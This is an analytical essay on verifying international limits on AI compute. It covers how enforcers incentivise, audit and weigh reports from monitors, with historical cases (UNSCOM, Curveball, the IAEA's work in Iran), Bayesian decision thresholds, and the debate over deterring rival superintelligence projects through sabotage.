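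Raising the reward looks like the easiest option because it needs no inspectors. The table shows what happens as the enforcer raises it. The last column gives the result for a neighbour that accuses the rival despite finding nothing, assuming the accusation costs the neighbour the same 100.

| Reward for a report | Chance of discovery needed for the neighbour to report a real breach | Neighbour's result from a false accusation |
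|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 25% | −100 |
| 20 | More than 20% | −80 |
| 60 | More than 10% | −40 |
| 100 | Any chance at all | 0 |
| 120 | None | +20 |

Once the reward exceeds 100, the neighbour profits from every accusation, true or false. A penalty for false accusations raises this limit. If the enforcer exposes one in five false accusations and imposes a penalty of 200, the expected penalty is 40, and the neighbour profits from false accusations only when the reward exceeds 140. But false accusations are difficult to expose, because the neighbour can always claim that the rival moved the chips before anyone looked.

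The enforcer also seldom knows how much the monitor would lose by making an accusation. A reward of 60 is safe with a neighbour that would lose 100, but it would encourage false alarms from one that would lose only 40. A hostile neighbour that enjoys seeing the rival punished may make false accusations without any reward. The enforcer could pay only for breaches it confirms independently. If it can confirm half of them, it must offer 40 to give the neighbour an expected 20. Monitors would then concentrate on large sites that satellites can confirm and neglect the small ones, where the enforcer most needs their help.

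The neighbour is also rarely certain of what it has found. If the enforcer penalises every missed breach it discovers, including honest mistakes, the chance of discovery determines how sure the neighbour must be before it reports. At a 25% chance of discovery, the expected penalty for staying silent about a real breach is 100, and the neighbour reports only if it thinks a breach is more than 80% likely. At 50%, the expected penalty is 200, and the neighbour reports anything it thinks is more than 40% likely. Stricter auditing therefore produces more reports based on weak evidence, some of which will be false alarms.

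### Random audits and opposed monitors

A random audit is the most direct way to raise the chance of discovery. Suppose a host government has inspected 50 data centres and cleared them all, although it knows that one holds smuggled chips. If the enforcer's inspectors revisit 11 of them at random, they have a 22% chance of including the one with the chips, just enough to make honesty the host's better option in the example above. If inspectors who visit that site would find the chips only half the time, they need to revisit 21.

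The enforcer must choose the sites after the host has reported, and the operators must not learn of the visits in advance, as German factories usually did in the 1920s. Visiting inspectors have no history with the data centre's managers, so they are less likely to collude in the way Tirole describes. But the host has to let them in, and it may take the request as an insult. Audits are also of little use when the monitor is spying on the rival's territory, where the enforcer cannot send inspectors. The enforcer would then discover a hidden breach only by luck, for example through a defector, and its chance of doing so may never reach 20%.

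A second monitor with the opposite leaning can provide some of the information that audits miss. In the earlier example, a neighbour traded with the rival and shared a recording from inside a building only if it showed no chips. If each building had a 30% chance of containing chips, and the neighbour had a 50% chance of having been inside it, the enforcer would receive recordings from 35% of the buildings.

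The example can also include a hostile neighbour that has the same 50% chance of having been inside each building but shares only recordings that show chips. With both neighbours, the enforcer receives conclusive evidence about half the buildings, including half of those with chips. If neither neighbour shares a recording of a building, the chance that it contains chips stays at 30%, because buildings with and without chips are equally likely to go unreported.

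This works because neither neighbour can forge a recording. If they could send only written or spoken reports, the trading neighbour might report no violations and the hostile one might report violations at every building, and the enforcer would learn nothing. Using two neighbours means that the enforcer has to pay for two sets of sources and that twice as many people learn which sites it suspects. If both neighbours buy their information from the same informant, he can mislead both.

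### Raw evidence and joint teams

An enforcer can judge a report better if it sees the recording, the electricity bill or the interview notes behind it. A former intelligence official interviewed for *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) said that sharing raw intelligence lets agencies "check each other's homework". This checking is difficult for South Korea, which has few satellite images or intercepts of its own with which to challenge American conclusions about North Korea. Some South Koreans claim that Washington knowingly gave them false information about North Korean sales of nuclear material to Libya.

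Raw evidence is hard for an enforcer to use. Walsh points out that intercepted messages mean little without people who can interpret them, and an enforcer often relies on a neighbour because it lacks such people. The monitor also has a good reason not to share raw evidence. An officer from outside the United States told Byman that smaller countries fear revealing their sources to the Americans, who could outbid them and recruit the sources. As a compromise, the enforcer could pick one report in ten at random and read the material behind it at the monitor's headquarters, without taking copies or learning names. It might then detect exaggeration, but it could not tell whether the informant was real.

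In a joint team, the enforcer's officers see evidence as the monitor collects it, which makes it harder for the monitor to leave out inconvenient evidence. The Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly staff many of their intelligence facilities. Byman reports that working together in this way has built trust among them over the years. They have also reportedly agreed not to spy on one another, which reassures each host that visiting officers have come to help.

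Most partners have no such agreement, and Byman notes that services can use liaison work to recruit each other's staff. Some partners refuse to let outsiders observe their work. Walsh reports that American officials once complained that Saudi Arabia would not let them watch interrogations of suspected terrorists. A joint team can also leave the enforcer unable to deny its involvement, because the rival may arrest one of the enforcer's officers along with the neighbour's courier.

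### Paying for effort and installing hardware

To avoid paying for accusations, the enforcer can pay for the search itself. It might pay the neighbour 2 for each of 50 buildings it visits, whatever it finds. The neighbour then has a reason to look and no financial reason to invent a breach. But if it finds chips, it still loses 100 by reporting them, and it keeps its fee if it stays silent. The enforcer therefore needs to combine these payments with audits or some other threat of discovering what the neighbour conceals.

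The monitor might also visit only buildings that it expects to be empty, or walk through buildings without inspecting them. The enforcer can prevent the first problem by choosing the buildings itself, and detect the second by including a few whose contents it already knows. If the monitor reports no chips in a building where the enforcer knows there are 500, either the inspectors were careless or the monitor is hiding something.

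Hardware checks can bypass the monitor. A chip's location reply goes straight to the enforcer's server, so the host government cannot edit it, and a sealed power meter could work the same way. These checks cost little to run, but they miss any chips that a smuggler keeps offline, and the host could disconnect a meter and blame a network fault. The host and the operator also cannot be sure what else the device transmits unless their own engineers are allowed to examine it.

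### Giving the monitor leads

The monitor also needs information from the enforcer. If the enforcer intercepts a call about a converted factory and tells the monitor, the monitor could check the site in a day, while a search of the whole province might take months. But asking the monitor to check may reveal how the enforcer found out. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, calls this a disclosure dilemma. A state that knows of a violation would benefit from exposing it, but the violator and others could then adapt, for example by changing telephones or arresting an informant.

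The dilemma often leads states to stay silent. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries to act, but withheld it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States did publish its evidence of Soviet missiles. This brought enormous diplomatic benefits, but the Director of the CIA concluded the next year that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

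A state can remove sensitive details from intelligence before sharing it, a practice known as scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson point out that the recipient may then have too little detail to investigate, and that it has no way to judge whether the sender is manipulating it. A neighbour told only that "there is a hidden data centre in the north" faces both problems.

Decoys would protect the source better. The enforcer could ask the neighbour to inspect ten buildings when it suspects only one. A spy who reads the list then has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the suspected building. The nine extra visits take more work, but they also test the neighbour's honesty if the enforcer already knows what some of those buildings contain. This protection is weaker if the rival knows which building on the list is its own, because it will realise that the enforcer may suspect that building.

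Enforcers also withhold leads for more routine reasons. Byman, who drew on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts, finds that American agencies often mark material as closed to all foreigners even when it reveals no sensitive source. Officers risk harsh penalties for sharing too much, and the partners' computer systems are often incompatible. Singapore has complained that Washington did not supply all the information it requested. These obstacles may partly explain why, although the Americans may also have been protecting a criminal investigation.

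An enforcer may withhold a lead because it distrusts what the monitor would do with it. South Korean reports claim that when North Korean commandos landed from a submarine in 1996, the United States withheld detailed intelligence from South Korea to avoid an escalation. According to Byman, concern about such withholding helped prompt South Korea to develop its own signals intelligence. Withholding intelligence may therefore make a monitor more independent, which could help an enforcer that wants a second opinion.

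The monitor faces the same dilemma when it reports to the enforcer. Byman lists several American leaks of partners' secrets, including President Trump's disclosure of Israeli information about Syria in 2017, and finds that cooperation usually recovered. Courts pose another risk, because a judge may sometimes require the disclosure of foreign intelligence so that a defendant gets a fair trial. A neighbour that reports a chip smuggler might therefore see its evidence used in an American courtroom. It would be more willing to report if the enforcer agreed in advance to use the tip only as a lead and build any prosecution on other evidence.

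### Confidential disclosure to international bodies

The governments that a state trusts with its secrets may be too few to win a vote. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's Board of Governors, where the United States might show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia. An international body can help if it receives the evidence from the state in confidence, has its experts compare it with other sources, and publishes conclusions without the sensitive details.

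The body needs secure storage, staff who can judge the evidence and a reputation for being unbiased. It does not need perfect secrecy, because a state will share intelligence when it expects the benefit to exceed the harm. An official at one international body told Carnegie and Carson that its members assumed a few governments had hacked some of its systems. The members still found the system useful because it kept the information from everyone else.

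Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, test this idea using data on intelligence given to the IAEA. They conclude that stronger protection for secrets led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The second result is harder to accept than the first. They say the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible, but it could also have changed governments' interest in nuclear weapons.

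AI monitoring would involve commercial secrets as well as intelligence. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its companies' input costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding evidence against itself. A data-centre operator that withheld its customer list would create the same uncertainty. The operator would have less excuse for withholding the list if it could show it to a few officials who published only whether any customer exceeded the limit.

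States share intelligence selectively even when it will be kept confidential. Carnegie and Carson expect them to disclose evidence against rivals and withhold evidence against friends, and outsiders will usually not know what was withheld. An AI inspectorate could therefore receive excellent intelligence about Chinese data centres and none about those of American allies. If the restricted actor is a member of the inspectorate, the enforcer would also worry that staff might pass its secrets to that actor. The enforcer might brief only a few vetted officials, but the restricted actor could then reasonably object that it cannot examine the evidence against it.

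Nuclear inspectors have faced these difficulties for decades. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national agencies and international inspectorates complement each other. Agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. He notes that sharing intelligence between them is controversial but seems to have become more common, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran. He considers such sharing critical to verification despite the risks to both sides.

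A critic quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* sees a serious danger to the IAEA's independence and wants its Board to adopt rules for handling such intelligence. That proposal is compatible with Acton's view, since he also wants to make intelligence sharing less controversial. If an inspectorate investigates a tip before repeating it, the sender has less influence, although the sender still decides which suspicions the inspectorate investigates.

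### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent most of the 1990s finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It depended heavily on intelligence from governments. More than 30 supplied some, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane to take photographs for the inspectors. Time reports that Israel's Mossad provided scanners, which inspectors carried around the country in backpacks to intercept Iraqi security units' communications.

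American intelligence also used the inspections for its own purposes, in at least two ways. In the first, UNSCOM asked for help finding out how Iraq hid its weapons, and the United States installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999) reports that American officials passed the information relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Press reports said that information gained this way helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. The Clinton administration replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime.

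UNSCOM knew nothing about the second operation, which Gellman (1999) revealed in the *Washington Post*. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Inside the equipment they hid antennas that intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer emphasises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999) that this operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task of finding banned weapons. Butler, his predecessor and the UN Secretary-General all denied knowing about it.

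The first operation is harder to prevent in AI monitoring. A ban on hidden antennas is easy to write, and engineers from both sides can examine a device before anyone installs it. But an enforcer that helps a monitor trace how a rival conceals its chips will also learn about the rival's security forces, and it will still have that knowledge when it later plans an attack. UNSCOM's inspections exposed Iraq to the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

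The revelations badly damaged UNSCOM, but its inspections had already ended. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December. The detailed reports of spying came in the following three months. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, and gave itself a much larger role in managing it, according to the Washington Institute.

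The spying gave governments that already opposed UNSCOM a good argument against it, whatever the quality of its evidence. But the spying did not show that UNSCOM's findings were wrong. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports that a UN panel reviewed the work and found that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported missiles of banned range. The panel also concluded that the inspectors had eliminated the bulk of the banned weapons programmes, though important questions remained, especially about biological weapons.

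Amorim's panel wanted UNSCOM to employ its own inspectors where possible instead of borrowing them from governments. The Acronym Institute quotes the panel's recommendation that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only", meaning that governments would give intelligence to inspectors and receive none from them. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, also emphasised his staff's independence, but he told PBS that the best thing his inspectors could get would be evidence from a member state about where Iraq kept weapons.

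The Institute for Science and International Security considers a one-way flow of intelligence from governments to inspectors shortsighted. If inspectors tell a government whether its lead was right, the government learns which of its sources to believe and can provide better leads. Suppose an agency thinks there is an even chance that an informant is reliable, and that a reliable informant's leads are correct 70% of the time and a fabricator's only 10%. If three leads in a row are false, the chance that the informant is reliable falls below 4%. Without feedback, the agency would keep sending inspectors to the places he named.

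Controlled feedback seems better than a complete ban on feedback, provided that inspectors answer only the question in the lead. They could tell the enforcer whether the factory contained AI chips without describing its guards, layout or workers. Even a yes or no could help the enforcer choose a target. But a ban would prevent the enforcer from learning that it was wrong, and an enforcer with a false belief about a hidden data centre may be more dangerous to the rival than one that knows the truth.

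### When the enforcer has no other source

Supervision works only if the enforcer can punish the monitor without too much harm to itself, which may not be possible if the monitor is its only source. Walsh explains that two partners gain most from sharing when they specialise, for instance when one takes satellite photographs and the other recruits agents. Each then stops maintaining the skills that the other supplies, and neither can replace them quickly. The weaker partner gains leverage, because the stronger one would lose its intelligence on the target if the relationship ended.

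Even the United States depends on partners in this way. Byman cites an Australian defence study finding that the United States relies on Australia for all signals intelligence in Australia's main region and does not duplicate the work. Australia is a close ally and depends on the United States for much more, including 90% of the intelligence it received through the Five Eyes, according to a 2017 report. A client with the only informants near a rival's data centres might use the same position to demand weapons, money or chips, or might reveal what it knew a little at a time to keep the enforcer interested.

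In the worked example, the neighbour reported a breach only if the chance of discovery exceeded 20%, assuming that the enforcer would certainly impose the penalty of 400. If a client thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the enforcer would impose it, the expected penalty upon discovery falls to 100, and the chance of discovery must exceed 80%. If the client thinks the chance of punishment is one in five or less, no amount of auditing will make it report.

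A smaller penalty that the enforcer would certainly impose could therefore work better than a large one. Delaying a chip shipment worth 200 would make the client report honestly if the chance of discovery exceeded 40%. The enforcer can also keep a second source, even a poor one, so that it still has some information without the client. This gives up some of the savings from specialisation. The enforcer also has to start early because, as Byman notes, intelligence access can take years to build. If it waits until it suspects the client of lying, it will probably have to keep relying on that client in the meantime.

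## From the monitor's report to a decision

An enforcer that cannot replace a monitor it distrusts still has to decide what to do with each report. Suppose the neighbour in the running example says that the rival has hidden 15,000 H100-equivalents in a converted factory. The enforcer can work through the report in five steps:

1. Separate the evidence from the conclusion. The evidence is that an informant in the electricity company says the factory draws 15 megawatts day and night. The neighbour has concluded that the factory contains AI chips, but a bitcoin mine could draw the same power.
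2. Trace the source. The enforcer should find out whether the informant read the meter records himself, and whether a second report really comes from a second person.
3. Ask what the monitor would have said had there been no breach. If the neighbour would probably have accused the rival anyway, its accusation means little.
4. Update the probability of a breach.
5. Compare that probability with the threshold for the response under consideration.

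### Updating on an accusation

Suppose that, before any report, the enforcer thinks there is a 10% chance of a breach. A hawkish monitor reports 90% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 40% of clean cases. A lenient monitor reports only 30% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 1% of clean cases.

Of 1,000 such cases, 100 would be breaches and 900 would be clean. The hawkish monitor would make 90 correct accusations and 360 false ones, so its accusation raises the chance of a breach to 90/450, or 20%. The lenient monitor would make 30 correct accusations and 9 false ones, so its accusation raises the chance to 30/39, or 77%.

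The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The enforcer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if there is a breach than if there isn't. The ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for the hawkish monitor and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for the lenient one. If both accuse the rival and their errors are independent, the odds become 1/9 × 2.25 × 30 = 7.5 to 1, or 88%.

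Silence is also evidence. The hawkish monitor would stay silent in 10 of the 100 breaches and 540 of the 900 clean cases, so its silence lowers the chance of a breach to 1.8%. The lenient monitor's silence lowers it only to 7.3%, because it would have missed most breaches anyway. With two monitors there are four possible outcomes:

| Who accuses the rival | Chance of a breach | How often this happens |
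|---|---|---|
| Both | 88% | 3% |
| Only the lenient monitor | 36% | 1% |
| Only the hawkish monitor | 15% | 42% |
| Neither | 1.3% | 54% |

If only the lenient monitor makes an accusation, the enforcer should put the chance of a breach well below 77%, because the hawkish monitor would normally have reported a real breach too. These figures also assume that both monitors searched. If there is only an even chance that the hawkish monitor searched, and it never accuses without searching, its silence lowers the chance of a breach to 7% rather than 1.8%.

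Small errors in the false-alarm rate matter most for the monitor the enforcer trusts. If the lenient monitor raised false alarms in 5% of clean cases instead of 1%, its accusation would raise the chance of a breach to only 40%. To be reasonably sure the rate is no higher than 1%, the enforcer would need to see about 300 clean cases without a false alarm. No monitor of AI chips has such a record, so the enforcer should try several plausible rates and see whether its decision changes.

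The monitors' independence matters just as much. If three hawkish monitors independently accused the rival, the estimated chance of a breach would rise to 56%. If all three were repeating one informant's story, it would still be 20%.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *H* the harm of acting when there is no breach, and *B* the benefit of acting when there is one. Both are measured against doing nothing. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile only if *pB* is more than (1 − *p*)*H*. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

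*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose wrongly refusing a chip licence does 5 units of harm, mainly through lost sales and an offended partner, while rightly refusing one brings a benefit of 30. The threshold for refusal is then 5/35, or 14%. Suppose a strike on the factory would do 950 units of harm if the suspicion is wrong and bring a benefit of 50 if it is right. The threshold for a strike is then 950/1,000, or 95%.

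If the starting probability is 10%, refusing the licence requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the hawkish monitor's accusation is enough. The strike requires a ratio of 171. Accusations from both monitors have a combined ratio of 67.5, so even then the enforcer should not attack. The units are invented, but in general the same report can justify one response and fall far short of justifying another, so whether a report is credible enough depends on the response being considered.

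### Curveball

The United States handled most of these steps badly before it invaded Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007). He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The BND passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed it to the CIA. American intelligence knew him by the code name Curveball.

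The BND refused to let American officers question Curveball, telling them that he would not speak to Americans and spoke no English. According to Kundnani (2011), which draws on a book by the journalist Bob Drogin, there was another reason. Curveball had said that Iraq was using German-made equipment, and German officials feared another scandal about German companies and banned weapons. If so, Germany's fear of a scandal limited what the Americans could check but gave Germany no reason to exaggerate the Iraqi threat.

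One American did meet Curveball, in May 2000, to check him for medical signs of an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The visitor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reports that the visitor suspected Curveball of being an alcoholic and repeatedly clashed with the CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons.

Nobody took responsibility for checking the source. The DIA's human intelligence service thought its job was to pass reports on and left the judgement to analysts. The analysts found the story detailed and technically plausible, but this showed only that such plants could exist and not that Curveball had seen any. They also treated aerial photographs of buildings he had described as corroboration, although they showed no sign of the plants. The buildings would have been there whether or not he was lying, so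 the photographs had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Other photographs contradicted him. At one site, a wall crossed the path that he said the mobile plants used. Analysts dismissed this by speculating that the wall was temporary and meant to deceive satellites. They also took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden the plants well. But failing to find a plant should have made them at least slightly less confident that the programme existed, since finding one would have made them more confident.

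The number of reports was also misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the DIA circulated almost 100 of them between January 2000 and September 2001. American agencies cited several sources for the mobile plants in the joint estimate they published in October 2002. Two of the sources besides Curveball had supplied only one report each, and American intelligence had already judged a third to be a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", by which analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible. Policymakers could easily have read it as meaning that he was reliable.

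Doubts about Curveball reached the CIA before the war, but accounts differ on how clearly they were expressed. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a BND representative told him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the representative denied using the word "fabricator" and had warned only that nobody could verify this single source. In December 2002 the BND again refused access to Curveball but allowed the Americans to use his information publicly. Secretary of State Colin Powell did so at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

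Five senior BND officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. The officials had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but the December refusal and the private warnings fit their account better than they fit Powell's confidence.

After the invasion of Iraq, a CIA officer visited Curveball's family and former employers there. SpyTalk's *A CIA Officer Returns to Iraq* reports that one employer said Curveball had stolen equipment and sold it on the black market. The officer's superiors disliked the investigation, even though the evidence against him was by then overwhelming. American investigators found no sign of mobile weapons plants and concluded that two captured trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Curveball's false report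 was a vivid part of the public case for the war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

An enforcer without access to a source can still do three things the Americans failed to do: count informants instead of reports, pass along the monitor's private doubts with its official text, and treat a refusal of access as a limit on how probable it can consider the source's claims.

### Israeli intelligence and the Iran file

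The IAEA had a similar problem with Iran, since much of its information came from governments that wanted Iran punished. Its advantage was that it could question Iran and take samples.

In 2011 the IAEA published a list of 12 areas in which Iran might have worked on a nuclear weapon. It judged the information "overall, credible" because independent sources agreed on the technical details, people, organisations and dates. It did not name the governments that supplied the information, so outsiders cannot tell which items came from Israel. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes how the agency then tested the information. Iran submitted written explanations in August 2015. The agency replied with questions that set out the indications in each area, and its experts met Iranian officials and visited sites over the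 following weeks.

The most contested site was a building at the Parchin military complex. Governments had told the agency that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000 for tests with up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. When the agency's director general visited in September 2015, he saw no cylinder. Samples showed none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage would have left. Iran then produced an aerial photograph to dispute the satellite evidence. The agency obtained new satellite images from other sources, and these again suggested that a large cylinder was there in the summer of 2000.

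The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation. But after the agency first asked for access in February 2012, Iran demolished nearby structures, scraped the ground and refurbished the building. The agency said this had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

Other allegations fared differently:

| Allegation | What the IAEA found in 2015 | Iran's position |
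|---|---|---|
| Iran had an organised weapons effort | A suitable organisation existed before the end of 2003; later work was not coordinated | Denied any such programme, but confirmed much of the information on its organisations |
| It modelled a nuclear explosive on computers | It did so before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete | Said such studies never took place |
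| Named workshops made missile parts for a new warhead | Two of the workshops existed and had the capabilities described | Showed the agency videos and allowed visits |
| Kilograms of uranium metal were available to the weapons effort | Any such quantity fell within the uncertainty of its measurements | Supplied records in which an apparent discrepancy could be explained by measurement error |
| Iran made neutron sources to start a nuclear explosion | One indication was weaker than previously thought | Denied any such work |

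Verifying that a workshop exists is a little like photographing the buildings Curveball described. It shows that whoever wrote the documents knew about the workshop, but not that anyone there worked on a nuclear warhead. The agency recorded the workshops as verified but did not claim to have confirmed the warhead project. It also said it had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009.

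Israel's role became public in April 2018, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel gave copies to the IAEA. The day after the presentation, IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings without endorsing the new claims. In September, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about another warehouse, at Turquzabad, and urged the agency to inspect it.

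Israel would probably have accused Iran whatever it had found, so the accusation alone was weak evidence. But inspectors could check the address. IAEA (2025) records that inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019 and two other undeclared sites in 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. An innocent warehouse would be much less likely to contain such particles. The agency explained to Iran in detail why it was asking questions, and asked it to explain the findings.

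The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued on 31 May, found that Iran had still given no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that three of the four sites under investigation belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. According to the IAEA report, the fourth site, Turquzabad, stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme between 2009 and 2018.

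Iran has long dismissed the Israeli documents as forgeries. It disputed the May report in a formal reply, the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025), which the IAEA circulated to all its members. Iran could argue that a hostile state had chosen what the inspectors saw, which is a fair reason to doubt that the file was complete but does not explain the uranium.

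The findings were strong evidence that Iran had concealed nuclear work, most of it about two decades old, but they did not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. Whether it was building one matters more for a decision to attack.

### Sabotage as a way to stop a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's project rather than let the rival gain such an advantage, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and perhaps ending with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

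The analogy is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival finishes its project. A state therefore has to judge how close the rival is. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, using the example of an American project and a Chinese response. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that the proposal depends on several uncertain steps to work as intended.

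The objection most relevant to monitoring came from Jason Ross Arnold, who argued in AI Frontiers that neither side could observe the other's progress well enough. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss an important new algorithm. A breakthrough could come too fast for spies to confirm, and each side might attack early because it expected the other to.

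This is dangerous because extreme beliefs about the stakes can lower the action threshold so far that weak evidence is enough to justify an attack. In the earlier example, a strike did 950 units of harm if wrong and brought a benefit of 50 if right, so the threshold was 95%. If the enforcer believed that the rival was about to gain permanent dominance, it might put the benefit at 9,000, and the threshold would fall to 950/9,950, or less than 10%. The enforcer's initial suspicion would then justify an attack before any monitor had reported, and a hawkish ally's warning, which raises the probability to 20%, would seem more than enough.

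An ally's warning about AI progress would also be hard to test. If the ally says that the rival has hidden 15,000 chips in a factory, the enforcer can photograph the factory. But if the ally says that the rival's AI systems have begun designing their own successors, there may be nothing to see from outside, and the ally's only source may be one employee whom it won't let anyone else meet.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that poor visibility is a problem of the AI race, with or without MAIM. Frightened states might attack on bad intelligence in either case, so it is better for them to agree on how to communicate, verify and escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence to take months to years, which would leave time to respond. Verification could also let states enforce earlier limits with wider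 safety margins.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that MAIM creates the visibility problem, but it doesn't solve that problem. A policy of preparing sabotage still makes it more important that governments' reports are right. The improvements in verification would help most, and the proposal depends on states agreeing to them before a crisis.

Critics also disagree about red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while AI progress has no such obvious moment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a useful line and that deterrence can work without precise ones. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a severe response, yet nobody has taken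 down its power grid with a cyberattack. Ambiguity may discourage a rival from approaching the line, but it also gives an ally with a stake in the outcome more room to claim that the rival has crossed it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a project's owner loses about as much by halting it as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clearer. The second point is weaker, because a government that fears sabotage has good reason to protect an innocent project too.

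Some researchers would rather make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. This conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a major escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack.

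### Graded responses

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply relies heavily on escalation in steps. This is useful for any limit on compute, because a response that matches the strength of the evidence does less damage if the report is false. The table adds a demand for an explanation and a trade embargo to the responses in the earlier example. Its last three columns give the expected gain or loss from each response at the probabilities produced by the hawkish monitor, the lenient monitor and both together.

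| Response | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Threshold | At 20% | At 77% | At 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | 1 | 19 | 5% | +3 | +14 | +17 |
| Refuse a licence | 5 | 30 | 14% | +2 | +21.9 | +26 |
| Impose an embargo | 40 | 40 | 50% | −24 | +21.5 | +31 |
| Strike the factory | 950 | 50 | 95% | −750 | −181 | −68 |

At a probability of 20%, refusing a licence is better than doing nothing, but demanding an explanation is better still. At 77%, refusing the licence is slightly better than the embargo, even though the probability is well above the embargo's threshold. A probability above a response's threshold therefore shows only that the response is better than doing nothing, and the enforcer still has to compare it with milder ones.

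A good early step also produces evidence. Requesting serial numbers or a visit may settle the question, while an embargo punishes the rival without revealing what is in the factory. The enforcer should generally take reversible steps before irreversible ones. Delaney adds that gradual escalation can show a rival where the red lines are and leave time for negotiation.

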